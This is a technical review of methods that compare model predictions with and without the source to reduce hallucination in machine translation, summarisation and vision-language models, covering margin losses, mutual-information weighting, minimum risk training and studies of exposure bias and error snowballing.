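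The test could also discard good data. It treats a margin of −0.001 the same as one of −0.9, although tiny negative margins can easily occur where both models predict a token well. A correct translation may also fail because it is difficult. For example, if the translation model has not yet learned a technical term in the source, it may assign high probability to the wrong English words and give the right ones a lower probability than the language model does. Skipping the pair then removes an example from which the model could have learned the term. Conversely, a mostly faithful reference with one invented phrase will usually pass, and MTO will then train the model to reproduce that phrase.

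A year earlier, *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) used a similar ratio to detect unsupported text in training data. It counts the tokens on which a prefix-only model has a lower loss than a conditional one, which is the same as a negative margin, but only if the conditional model's first choice is also wrong. This condition excludes the harmless cases in which both models predict the token correctly and the prefix-only model is slightly more certain.

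### Using source dependence as a training weight

Zhang and colleagues replaced the difference p − q with log(p/q), the pointwise mutual information between the token and the source, given the prefix. The two measures can rank tokens differently. A token with p = 0.02 and q = 0.001 has a margin of only 0.019, although the source makes it 20 times more probable. A token with p = 0.95 and q = 0.50 has a much larger margin, 0.45, although the source makes it less than twice as probable.

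Zhang and colleagues also use the measure differently, multiplying each token's cross-entropy by a weight that rises with log(p/q) rather than adding a second loss. The weight has two parts. The token weight compares a token with the rest of its sentence, and the sentence weight compares the sentence's average with other sentences in the same batch. A token one standard deviation above its sentence's mean gets a token weight of 1.1. A sentence two standard deviations below the batch mean gets a sentence weight of 0.4, and only sentences more than 3.3 standard deviations below it drop out entirely. Doubtful pairs therefore lose influence gradually, whereas MSO uses a sharp cut-off.

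MTO trains the model harder on an isolated token with a strongly negative margin, while Zhang and colleagues' method reduces the token's weight. The right treatment depends on why the margin is negative. A word the model mistranslates needs more training, and a reference word the source doesn't support needs less, but neither p − q nor log(p/q) distinguishes the two cases.

Zhang and colleagues also tried stronger language models, but these brought no further improvement. They suspect that the sharper predictions of a stronger model make log(p/q) vary too much. In their English-German experiments, the auxiliary model raised the number of trainable parameters from 65 million to 101 million and the time for 100,000 training steps from 10 hours to 12.

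Some evidence from image description supports the opposite weighting. In *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026) compared the probabilities a vision-language model gave each training token with the original image and with a very noisy copy. They divided the difference by the larger of the two probabilities, so the score again lies between −1 and 1. In the second half of training, they gave more weight either to tokens with negative scores or to tokens with positive scores. The weighting was mild, with the most emphasised token in a caption counting at most 1.65 times as much as the least emphasised.

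When the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, a vision-language model, was trained on 23,000 detailed descriptions, 54.2% of its captions mentioned an object that was not in the picture. Emphasising negative tokens reduced the figure to 51.2%, and emphasising positive tokens raised it to 56.8%. Shen and colleagues explain that most positive tokens carry visual detail, including objects wrongly mentioned in the training captions, while negative tokens are mostly words that do not name objects. On a larger set of 150,000 examples, however, both weightings lowered the rate, from 57.0% to 48.8% for negative tokens and to 52.2% for positive ones.

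They also tried removing whole training examples, as MSO does. Discarding the 10% with the lowest total scores reduced the rate from 57.0% to 49.2%, while discarding the 10% with the highest scores reduced it to 44.4%. At 20%, the order reversed, with rates of 46.8% for discarding the lowest scores and 48.4% for the highest. Removing a random 10% also lowered the rate, to 52.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points could be chance. The experiments give some support to MSO's practice of dropping pairs with low source dependence, but also suggest that highly source-dependent examples can do harm when their references are unreliable.

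### Training only on correct prefixes

MTO and MSO both compute p and q given a prefix of the reference. Miao and colleagues used the translation toolkit OpenNMT. It trains its decoder by teacher forcing, according to a reply in the forum thread *How is loss function computed OpenNMT?*. The margin loss therefore does not train the model to recover from its own mistakes.

MTO may still reduce the effect of exposure bias indirectly. The first error in any translation follows a correct prefix, so giving the right token a higher probability at that point makes the error rarer. Minimum risk training, an alternative to token-by-token training, addresses exposure bias directly by scoring translations sampled from the model itself.

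Comparing predictions with and without the source does not in itself require a reference. *ScaleCap* (2025) applies the comparison to captions that a vision-language model has already written. It computes each token's probability with and without the image, using the model's own earlier words as the prefix both times, and treats a small difference as a possible sign of hallucination. It then removes whole sentences, because removing single words would make the caption less fluent.

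## Training experiments with the margin objective

Miao and colleagues tested MTO and MSO on three standard translation tasks: English-German (4.5 million training pairs), Chinese-English (20.5 million) and English-French (about 36 million). All the models are base-size Transformers with six encoder and six decoder layers. The researchers trained each one for 300,000 steps, so extra training cannot explain the differences between them. One baseline is an ordinary Transformer. Another is trained jointly with the auxiliary language model throughout but without the margin loss, which separates the effect of the margin loss from that of sharing layers with a language model.

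The table gives BLEU scores for all three tasks and human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for Chinese-English.

| Model | English-German | English-French | Chinese-English | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 27.22 | 41.07 | 25.75 | 4.04 | 4.66 |
| Joint training only | 27.97 | 41.14 | 25.90 | 4.12 | 4.86 |
| MTO | 28.47 | 41.56 | 26.94 | 4.26 | 4.87 |
| MSO | 28.58 | 41.70 | 27.25 | 4.41 | 4.91 |

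### BLEU scores

MSO beats the ordinary Transformer by 1.36 points in English-German, 0.63 in English-French and 1.50 in Chinese-English. Joint training alone provides 0.75, 0.07 and 0.15 of those points, respectively. Miao and colleagues suspect that it helps more in English-German because that training set is smaller. The margin loss adds 0.50, 0.42 and 1.04 points, and skipping mismatched pairs adds another 0.11, 0.14 and 0.31.

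MTO and MSO are significantly better than both baselines (p < 0.01) in a test that resamples the test sentences. This test estimates whether the difference would hold on other sentences, but not whether it would hold after retraining. Zhang and colleagues, who trained the same type of baseline at least three times for their work on mutual information, found a standard deviation of about 0.2 BLEU for both language pairs. The 1.04-point difference in Chinese-English is much larger than that, but the 0.11 points that MSO adds to MTO in English-German are smaller.

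Zhang and colleagues' English-German baseline also scored 28.10 on the same test set, only 0.48 points below MSO. The two groups used different toolkits, so the comparison is rough, but some of MSO's gain may just make up for a weak baseline. MTO's Chinese-English gain over the ordinary Transformer was also inconsistent, at 1.19 points on the test set but only 0.42 on the validation set, even though Miao and colleagues had chosen λ for its validation performance.

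### Human ratings

Three annotators rated translations of 100 sentences from the Chinese-English test set. MSO raised adequacy by 0.37 and fluency by 0.25, with joint training accounting for 0.08 of the adequacy gain and 0.20 of the fluency gain. That the remaining gain is mostly in adequacy is the paper's best evidence for its theory, because a loss that makes the model use the source should mainly improve adequacy. However, Miao and colleagues do not report agreement between annotators or a significance test for the ratings.

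They also did not count hallucinations. Fewer hallucinations could explain only a small part of the adequacy gain. An average increase of 0.37 over 100 sentences is 37 rating points in total, and replacing a completely detached translation with a perfect one adds at most 4. At the rates of 0.2% to 2% that Guerreiro and colleagues cite, the sample would contain at most about two hallucinations, and fixing both would add at most 8 points. Most of the gain therefore probably came from fixing ordinary errors, such as wrong or missing details.

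The three sample translations in the paper's appendix fit this interpretation. Only one of the baseline's translations contains clearly invented content. It adds "China said on Tuesday" to a report that does not mention Tuesday, and omits both the date and the embassy website named as the source of the news. MSO removes "Tuesday" and restores the website, but dates the website's report to 5 November instead of the 4th, an error that also appears in the human reference. In the other two examples, the baseline garbles the order of events and leaves out parts of the sentence.

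### Changes in the margin

On 100,000 Chinese-English training pairs, the mean margin rose from 0.33 with joint training to 0.44 with either MTO or MSO. The share of tokens with negative margins fell from 12.45% to 10.17% with MTO and to 10.89% with MSO. A loss that rewards larger margins should produce larger margins, especially on the training data, though Miao and colleagues take these results as a sign that their objectives work.

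The auxiliary language model had already converged, so the rise in the mean margin is nearly the same as a rise of 0.11 in the mean probability of the reference tokens. That probability can rise without the model using the source more.

The share of negative margins is not a reliable measure of quality either. MSO leaves more negative margins than MTO but has higher BLEU and adequacy. Miao and colleagues explain that MSO does not train on mismatched pairs, so the tokens in those pairs keep their negative margins, as they should.

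### Is the language model needed?

Miao and colleagues ran their ablations on Chinese-English, where joint training alone scores 25.90. Adding the margin objective raises the score to 26.94 with the quintic function, 26.45 with the cube, 26.13 with the linear function and between 26.07 and 26.24 with the logarithmic one. Without the weight 1 − p, the quintic version scores 25.85. Neither the ablations nor the appendix includes the control suggested in the previous section, which keeps the penalty on 1 − p but drops the language model.

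Without that run, the gain could come from making training less sensitive to bad references. A reference word that does not match the source usually has a very low probability, and the penalty shifts training away from such words and towards those the model already predicts moderately well. *Normalizing Mutual Information for Robust Adaptive Training for Translation* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) likewise groups Miao and colleagues' method with methods that weight tokens differently in training.

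Zhang and colleagues' experiments count slightly against this alternative explanation, but they cannot replace the missing run. The anti-focal loss also shifts emphasis towards well-predicted tokens. The focal loss favours poorly predicted tokens, yet it still gained 0.33 BLEU in English-German and 0.01 in Chinese-English, somewhat less than the anti-focal loss. For both losses, Zhang and colleagues used a mild setting, selected by tuning, that changes the weights by no more than 10%. If a strong shift towards well-predicted tokens were enough to explain MTO's gain, one might expect tuning to have favoured a stronger setting for the anti-focal loss.

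### The margin loss in summarisation

Chen and colleagues added the quintic margin loss to a summariser called FES, which also learns to answer questions about the article and uses those answers to guide the decoder's attention. They built it on existing models, using BART for CNN and Daily Mail articles and PEGASUS for the BBC articles in the XSum dataset. They measured faithfulness with FactCC, a classifier that checks a summary against its article, and QuestEval, which compares answers to questions about the two texts.

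The ablation on the CNN and Daily Mail articles shows a modest effect of the margin loss:

| Model | ROUGE-2 | FactCC | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 21.53 | 51.11 | 31.93 |
| FES | 22.84 | 55.23 | 35.50 |
| FES without margin loss | 22.26 | 54.60 | 34.93 |
| FES without question answering | 21.86 | 54.18 | 34.90 |

Removing the margin loss lowers FactCC by 0.63 points and QuestEval by 0.57, about 15% of the full system's advantage over BART on each score. The loss might have a larger effect on its own, because the version without question answering still beats BART by 3.07 points of FactCC. But that version also receives a list of entities from the article, and no run separates their effects. The full system's QuestEval score is probably inflated, since Chen and colleagues generated the training questions with the QuestEval tool.

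Two annotators also compared 100 FES summaries from each dataset with those of the underlying model. They judged FES more factually consistent than BART in 12% of cases and less consistent in 7%. They judged it more consistent than PEGASUS in 16% of cases and less consistent in 6%. The annotators rated the complete system, so their ratings do not isolate the effect of the margin loss.

The same problem affects the margin statistics. FES has a smaller share of negative margins than BART (13.50% versus 15.83%) and a higher mean margin (0.33 versus 0.22). Chen and colleagues conclude that they have largely solved overconfidence, but FES also receives questions about the article, which could make the reference words more probable even without the margin loss.

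In one of the paper's examples, both the baseline and FES wrongly attribute a summary to "Ruben Navarrette", a name that appears in the training data but not in the article. If the training summaries often start with such a name, the margin loss rewards the model for reproducing it.

### Weighting tokens by mutual information

Zhang and colleagues' method, described in the previous section, gives more weight to tokens and sentence pairs with high mutual information between source and output. It raised BLEU from 28.10 to 29.01 for English-German translation and from 25.36 to 26.21 for Chinese-English, averaged over at least three runs. Three annotators also rated translations of 100 Chinese-English sentences, with substantial agreement (kappa above 0.6). The method raised the average adequacy rating from 4.25 to 4.53 and the average fluency rating from 4.69 to 4.75.

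Much of this gain seems to come from handling bad training pairs. On the English-German validation set, weighting whole sentence pairs added 0.44 points, weighting individual tokens added 0.29, and doing both added 0.54. Sentence weights mainly reduce the influence of mismatched pairs and do not identify which words in a good translation depend on the source.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a loss that pulls the translation model's predictions towards those of a prefix-only language model. It raised validation BLEU by 0.49 points, nearly as much as their own method, but the gains on the test sets were only 0.17 in English-German and 0.35 in Chinese-English. If over-reliance on the prefix were the main weakness of translation models, this loss should have made translations worse. The pull was weak and may have helped by smoothing the predictions, so the result does not refute the over-reliance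 account. However, higher BLEU is poor evidence for that account, because a loss that pushes in the opposite direction to their method can also raise it.

Lee and colleagues found much smaller gains when they reran Zhang and colleagues' method. In English-German, BLEU rose from 27.95 to 28.10, a gain of 0.15 instead of 0.91. In German-English, with 160,000 training pairs, it fell from 35.27 to 35.16. Lee and colleagues argue that mutual information has no fixed upper limit and can be large just because a pair is improbable, so noisy pairs may receive too much weight. They divide mutual information by −log p(x, y), where p(x, y) is the joint probability of source and translation. The result cannot exceed 1, but calculating it requires another language model for the source side.

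This normalised version did no better on BLEU, with 28.09 in English-German and 35.28 in German-English. It improved COMET, a neural quality score, from 40.58 to 41.40 in German-English and from 56.02 to 57.32 in English-Romanian. Lee and colleagues also observed that, because their model followed the source closely, it sometimes translated idioms word for word and lost the meaning.

### Training on attribution scores

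In *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) based a loss on how a model distributes credit among the source words. They studied a Romanian-English model that often hallucinated. For example, it translated a sentence about a journalist founding a periodical as a statement about an article of an EU directive.

They used human quality scores to select 567 very poor translations, which they treated as hallucinations, and 3,134 very good ones. Credit was spread more evenly over the source in the poor translations (entropy 3.91) than in the good ones (3.51). They therefore added this entropy to the cross-entropy loss to encourage the model to base each output word on a few source words. The added term does not increase the source's total share of credit relative to the prefix, so it addresses vague use of the source more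 directly than over-reliance on the prefix.

The dataset had no reference translations, so Tang and colleagues translated the output back into Romanian and measured its BLEU against the source sentences. Compared with continued ordinary training, the new loss raised BLEU from 10.71 to 24.46 on poorly translated sentences and from 35.29 to 44.90 on well-translated ones. The large gain on the second set is suspicious, because the original model had already translated those sentences well. Continued ordinary training may have damaged the baseline, which would also account for part of the gain on the first set.

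### Training against hallucinated translations

None of these translation experiments measured a hallucination rate on ordinary text. In *Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*'s full study, *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) measured one for ALMA-7B-R, a language model specialised for translation. They had it translate millions of English news sentences into five languages and flagged hallucinations with an automatic detector that compares the meaning of source and translation. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones.

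For each hallucination, they sampled 40 new translations and kept the one closest in meaning to the source, provided that it passed the detector. This gave between 671 and 8,349 training pairs per language, each with a good and a bad translation of the same sentence. Their loss combines ordinary training on the good translation with a preference term:

−log σ(β log [p(good | x) / p(bad | x)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the good translation becomes more probable relative to the bad one. An added term gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in quality.

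On 500,000 new sentences per language, the average hallucination rate fell from 0.127% to 0.005%, or from 599 hallucinations to 24. Overall quality, measured by COMET, dropped from 81.8 to 80.8, but recovered to 81.6 when Tang and colleagues mixed in general translation preferences. The average hallucination rate also fell from 0.273% to 0.030% across French, Italian and Spanish, which were not part of this training.

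Both parts of the loss were necessary. Ordinary training on the good translations alone reduced the hallucination rate only to 0.078%, and increased the number of hallucinations in Czech, German and Icelandic. The preference term alone worked well in four languages but raised the number of hallucinations in Russian from 186 to 83,836. A loss that only widens the gap between two translations can be minimized by making the bad one very improbable, without making good translations more likely.

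The same detector selected the training examples and measured the result, which may exaggerate the benefit. A separate check for repeated phrases also showed an improvement. With a looser definition of hallucination, the reduction is 75% (from 1.067% to 0.271% of translations) instead of 96%.

Training on a few thousand examples can remove most detected hallucinations, but these results give little evidence about the cause. The loss compares two translations of the same source and never removes the source, so it would penalise a hallucination whatever produced it. In each language, between 58% and 86% of the original hallucinations were also repetitive, so the averages are weaker evidence about fluent, detached ones.

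### Rewarding use of the image

Recent work on vision-language models again compares predictions with and without the source, this time in reinforcement learning. In a common procedure called GRPO, a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the correct ones more probable. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors of a model trained this way and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. They then added a reward for the difference between the model's predictions with the intact image and with a copy that has 60% of its patches hidden.

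With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 58.78% to 61.66%. The gain was 5.26 points on tasks that depend heavily on the image and 0.99 on the others, as expected if the reward improves use of the image. In a manual check, perception errors fell by 30.5%. The paper's largest reported gain, from 55.01% to 63.16%, overstates the benefit because it came from a different training procedure whose baseline collapsed late in training.

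The reward can also make training collapse. In MTO the language model is fixed, but here both predictions come from the model being trained, so it can also widen the gap between them by making its answer less probable when the image is hidden. When Wang and colleagues raised the reward's weight from 0.02 to 0.04, the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell to 34.38%, compared with 47.92% without the reward. In another collapsed run, the model wrote unrelated words in the middle of its reasoning. Hiding the entire image made training collapse sooner, and Wang and colleagues suggest that doing so teaches the model to attend to the image regardless of its content.

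The image-description experiments by Shen and colleagues show the same difference between using an image and describing it correctly. Emphasising words that depend on the image increased the number of real objects mentioned in all five combinations of model and training data, but in two of them it also raised the share of captions with an invented object. Emphasising words that became less probable with the clear image lowered that share in all five.

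Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Evidence*, use a similar reward without any correct answers to learn from. Their method, ViDeR, samples 32 responses to a question and rewards each according to how many others give the same answer. It then hides the parts of the image that received the most attention during a response and measures how much less probable the reasoning becomes. The reward is

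R = f × (1 + S)

where f is the share of responses with that answer and S, between 0 and 1, measures the drop. In one of their examples, two responses choose the same answer. One denies that a Walgreens store is visible and guesses from how people usually navigate, while the other cites the store's sign. The second receives the larger reward.

After ViDeR training on 20 unlabelled questions per benchmark, a model with 0.8 billion parameters averaged 65.88% over eight benchmarks, compared with 64.52% for a similar method that rewards agreement alone and 63.09% before training. ViDeR also had the highest average for the other five models tested. S can at most double the reward, so a popular wrong answer can still receive a higher reward than a rare correct one. A response based on a misreading of the image can also score well on S, because its reasoning still depends on the image.

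*Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) describes a reward based on the share of the model's attention that goes to the image, with a bonus at positions where the model is uncertain about the next token. This signal is less direct because attention to the image does not guarantee that the image affects the prediction.

Higher accuracy does not guarantee that a model is using the image. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows a model trained by reinforcement learning that answers a question wrongly when given the image but correctly without it, using only cues in the question. A benchmark that counts correct answers would include the one the model reached without the image.

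## Experiments on errors in the preceding text

The margin objectives train models only on correct prefixes. Other experiments test whether errors in the prefix make later tokens less faithful to the source. Researchers have trained models on their own output, and have also given models text containing errors and examined what they write next.

### Minimum risk training

Wang and Sennrich used minimum risk training, which scores whole translations instead of single tokens. For a source x with reference y, the model samples several candidate translations. The loss is their average error, weighted by probability:

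R = Σ P̃(c | x) × Δ(c, y)

The sum runs over the candidates c, and Δ is a candidate's error, here 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score. Computing the true expected error would require summing over every possible translation, so Wang and Sennrich sampled four candidates per sentence. To get the weights P̃, they raised each candidate's probability to the power 0.005 and rescaled the results to sum to one. Such a small power makes the weights nearly equal, so a candidate 500 million times less probable than another gets only about 10% less weight.

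Differentiating R shows that training makes a candidate more probable if its error is below the weighted average and less probable if it is above. Suppose the four candidates have BLEU scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and equal weights. The average error is then 0.7, so the first candidate becomes more probable, the second does not change, and the last two become less probable.

Every token in a candidate follows a prefix that the model generated. A candidate that starts with an error scores close to zero if it never returns to the source, and somewhat better if it does. The model therefore learns from its own errors, which it cannot do under teacher forcing.

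### Hallucinations on unfamiliar text

Wang and Sennrich trained German-English models on medical text with the ordinary loss and then fine-tuned them with minimum risk training. They tested the models on medical text and on four domains that were not in the training data: IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Before fine-tuning, the models hallucinated in 1% to 2% of the medical translations and in 33% to 35% of the translations from the other domains.

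The table gives the hallucination rate on the unfamiliar domains at three beam sizes. Label smoothing is a common training technique that assigns a little of the target probability to tokens other than the reference token.

| Training | Beam 1 | Beam 4 | Beam 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label smoothing | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| The same, then minimum risk | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
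| The same, then minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% |

At the usual beam size of 4, minimum risk training lowered the rate from 35% to 29% without label smoothing and from 33% to 26% with it. Both reductions are statistically significant, with 500 rated translations per system. The rates for the other two beam sizes come from 200 translations each, so the three-point difference at beam size 1 could easily be due to chance.

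Minimum risk training seems to reduce hallucination by more than a general gain in quality would explain. Label smoothing alone raised BLEU on the unfamiliar domains by 1.5 points but lowered the hallucination rate by only 2 percentage points. Adding minimum risk training raised BLEU by another 0.8 points and lowered the hallucination rate by another 7 percentage points. It left BLEU on medical text unchanged.

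Some of the reduction in hallucinations may come from worse fluency, because Wang and Sennrich count output as a hallucination only if it is at least partly fluent. For a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth, the ordinary model wrote "Do not drive or use machines." After minimum risk training, the model wrote "Do not apply to dleugner", which contains a fragment of the German word for "denier". The raters found this version less fluent and still inadequate. Wang and Sennrich prefer it anyway because it is at least an attempt to translate the sentence.

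Minimum risk training also changes two things at once. It trains the model on prefixes the model generated, and its loss scores the whole sentence, so it heavily penalises a translation detached from the source, whatever the cause. No experiment separates these effects. About four-fifths of the hallucinations remained, so either exposure bias causes only a minority of them, or this training, which used four samples per sentence, removes only part of the bias.

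### The distractor test

To find the mechanism, Wang and Sennrich compared each reference with a distractor, a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set. They gave the model the German source and measured the average probability of each successive token in both texts.

On the unfamiliar domains, the ordinary model gave the reference a clearly higher probability than the distractor only at the first few positions. After that, the two texts' tokens had about the same probability, although the distractor was unrelated to the German source. After its first few words, a hallucination therefore has little or no disadvantage in probability compared with a correct translation. Minimum risk training raised the probabilities of later tokens in both texts, but more so in the references. Wang and Sennrich presume that the model had come to rely more on the source. Voita and colleagues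 later addressed this question by measuring source contributions under random prefixes.

The comparison favours the distractors because they are medical sentences, which resemble the model's training data, while the references come from domains outside it. Distractors from the same domain as the source would have shown how much of the result is due to familiar phrasing.

It is also unclear what a good model should predict after a wrong prefix. Once the output reads "Do not drive or", "use" is a sensible next word whatever the German sentence means, so giving it a high probability is not in itself an error.

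### Why wider beams produce more hallucinations

The distractor test may explain why hallucinations increase as the beam widens. Suppose a hallucination's first token is ten times less probable than the first token of a good translation, but each later token has a probability of 0.35, compared with 0.30 in the good translation. After 15 more tokens, the hallucination becomes more probable overall. A narrow beam would probably discard it at the first step, but a beam of 50 is likely to keep it long enough for this to happen. On medical text, the model gives the first words of the reference a much larger advantage in probability, so hallucinations rarely stay in the beam.

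Minimum risk training reduces but does not eliminate the increase in hallucinations at larger beam sizes. With label smoothing, increasing the beam size from 1 to 50 raises the hallucination rate by a relative 44% after ordinary training and 33% after minimum risk training.

However, the ordinary model already hallucinates in 27% of translations with greedy search. In those cases, the tokens the model ranked highest led the translation away from the source. The beam-size result explains only the additional hallucinations at larger beam sizes, which are a minority of all hallucinations even at a beam size of 50.

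### How much exposure bias matters

Other researchers had already questioned whether exposure bias does much harm. Translations into English are usually less accurate towards the end, and a common explanation was that errors accumulate. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this by training models that write from right to left. If accumulated errors were the main cause, these models should do worse on the left half of the sentence, which they write last. But in German-English translation, the left half scored higher than the right with both types of model, by 10.17 to 8.39 BLEU for the left-to-right model and by 9.41 to 7.83 for the right-to-left one.

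Wu and colleagues also supplied the correct prefix at every step of translation, so that no earlier error could affect the next word. The half of each translation written last gained more from this, which confirms that errors spread. The difference between the halves shrank but did not disappear. For left-to-right models, it fell from 1.78 to 1.46 points in German-English, from 1.30 to 1.07 in English-German and from 1.50 to 0.56 in English-Chinese. By this measure, error propagation accounts for about a fifth of the difference in the two German tasks and nearly two-thirds in the Chinese one. These shares may be too high, since a correct prefix also reveals the reference's choice of words.

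Wu and colleagues attribute much of the rest to sentence structure. English tends to put the main subject first and modifiers later, and the early part is more predictable. Japanese tends to do the reverse. In English-Japanese translation, the right half of the translation scored higher whether the model generated it left to right or right to left.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, reached a similar conclusion for language models that continue Wikipedia articles. They compared continuations of real text with continuations of the model's own text. Automatic scores differed by at most about 1%, and the gap did not grow as the prefix lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters scored the quality of both kinds nearly the same, at 3.61 and 3.59 out of 5 for 60-token prefixes. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the prefix,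 quality fell at first but recovered as the model generated more text.

Neither study measured hallucination. Wu and colleagues averaged BLEU over standard test sets, where hallucinations are rare. The models that He and colleagues tested had no source text, and raters judged how well a continuation read and how well it fitted the preceding text. A model can return to fluent text after an error and still get the facts wrong. For example, one continuation could pass as a good sentence in a biography, but it has an Australian air force officer flying Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war.

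Wang and Sennrich reply that the importance of exposure bias varies with the data. Their results support this, since minimum risk training left BLEU unchanged on medical text but reduced hallucinations on other text. All three studies are compatible if exposure bias does limited harm on familiar text and more harm where the model is already unsure how to begin.

### Language models with a source to follow

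In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied the same question in large language models and called the effect snowballing. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. Both models gave their answer in the first word more than 95% of the time and, when it was wrong, went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745. In a separate conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false justifications as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Since every claim they had to check was false, a tendency to answer "no" would inflate both figures.

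Only one of the three tasks in that study supplied a source. That task listed 12 flights between cities and asked whether a route existed, and the models sometimes invented a flight to support a wrong "yes". The other two tasks, on prime numbers and US senators, tested calculation and stored knowledge. These models are now old, but later experiments have tested the effect more directly.

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked models the same questions about the same images with and without a false description earlier in the conversation. With the description, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 fell from 71% to 15%. For 78% of the questions it had answered correctly without the description, it gave the answer the description implied. Every open model lost at least 31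 percentage points, while GPT-4V fell only from 60% to 52% and sometimes corrected the description.

The image was available both times, so the drop shows that the text overrode a source the model could use. But Zhong and colleagues had ChatGPT write each description to contradict the correct answer, so the drop is weak evidence of how often a model's own errors spread. In a smaller test that used the models' own descriptions, more than 59% of the answers that had been correct when the question was asked alone changed to match the earlier hallucination.

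A prefix can also increase hallucinations without containing any error. *CONCOR* (2026) gave a vision-language model either a neutral opening or one with added adjectives and colours but no new objects. The share of continuations that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 20.0% with the neutral opening to 31.7% with the descriptive one. However, the descriptive opening also made the model mention more objects, 195 instead of 135, and the share of those mentions that were false barely changed, from 23.7% to 24.1%. The increase is therefore not evidence that the model relied less on the image.

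*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studied long tasks using a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100.

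Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its earlier answers contain mistakes. Length alone cannot explain the effect, because models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but still got worse as errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model treats its earlier answers like worked examples and continues the pattern, including the mistakes. The result is consistent with over-reliance on previously generated tokens but does not establish it, because a wrong total could come from bad addition as well as from neglect of the source dictionary.

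Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. *Contextual Drag* (2026), however, tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles, and found that a failed attempt in the context made new solutions worse and more similar to it. The effect was smaller in frontier models, but labelling the attempt as incorrect generally did not remove the bias. The results may differ because a failed attempt at the same problem offers reasoning to reuse, whereas the earlier answers in the Qwen3 experiment were totals that did not help with the next addition.

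### Errors that lead to more errors without a source

Most recent work on this subject studies factual answers or reasoning, where no source determines the output. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked successive claims in long factual answers. Claims were more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor that rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in a model with 8 billion parameters. The larger model was still more reliable after an error. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model, which implies rates of roughly 50% and 80% after an unsupported claim.

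Such comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of an error from the difficulty of the subject. Chakrabarti tried to control for difficulty by using only answers with both kinds of claim, but one part of an answer can still be harder than another. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) has the same problem in its figures for AI agents. GPT-5 solved 90.9% of mathematics tasks when its code ran without errors and 61.5% when at least one error occurred, but harder tasks probably cause both the errors and the failures. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and Naeem did change the text, and found that replacing an answer's first wrong fact with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much as correcting it.

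Other studies trace wrong answers to the first token. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For 27 prompts, the model gave both correct and hallucinated answers, which usually diverged at the first token. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined cases where a model chose a wrong first token despite giving substantial probability to the correct answer. In instruction-tuned models, the probability of that wrong token rose with model size. Over-reliance on previously generated tokens may help explain why an error persists, but it cannot explain a wrong first token, because the model has not generated anything yet.

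Akarlar also copied internal states between correct and hallucinated runs. Copying from a hallucinated run spoiled up to 87.5% of correct answers, while copying from a correct run corrected at most 33.3% of wrong ones. He concludes that hallucinations are easy to trigger and hard to correct. But resampling the same prompts without any copying gave a correct answer only 10.4% of the time. Wrong answers were therefore already the usual result, which could explain much of the asymmetry.

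Fluent errors may harm a model's later predictions more than obvious ones. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, had GPT-2 write 32 tokens in the middle of a human text and then measured how well it predicted the next human word. The negative log-probability of that word rose by 8.7 to 9.6, depending on the decoding method, but by only 6.4 after 32 random tokens. The rise was largest after greedy search, which produced the most predictable text.

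This casts doubt on the recovery He and colleagues observed, because shuffled words may be easier to ignore than a fluent mistake. Yuan and colleagues also point out that exposure-bias studies usually score a continuation the model has adapted to its own prefix. They kept the human continuation fixed instead. Their experiment has no source, but a source resembles the fixed continuation in one way, since neither changes when the model makes a mistake.

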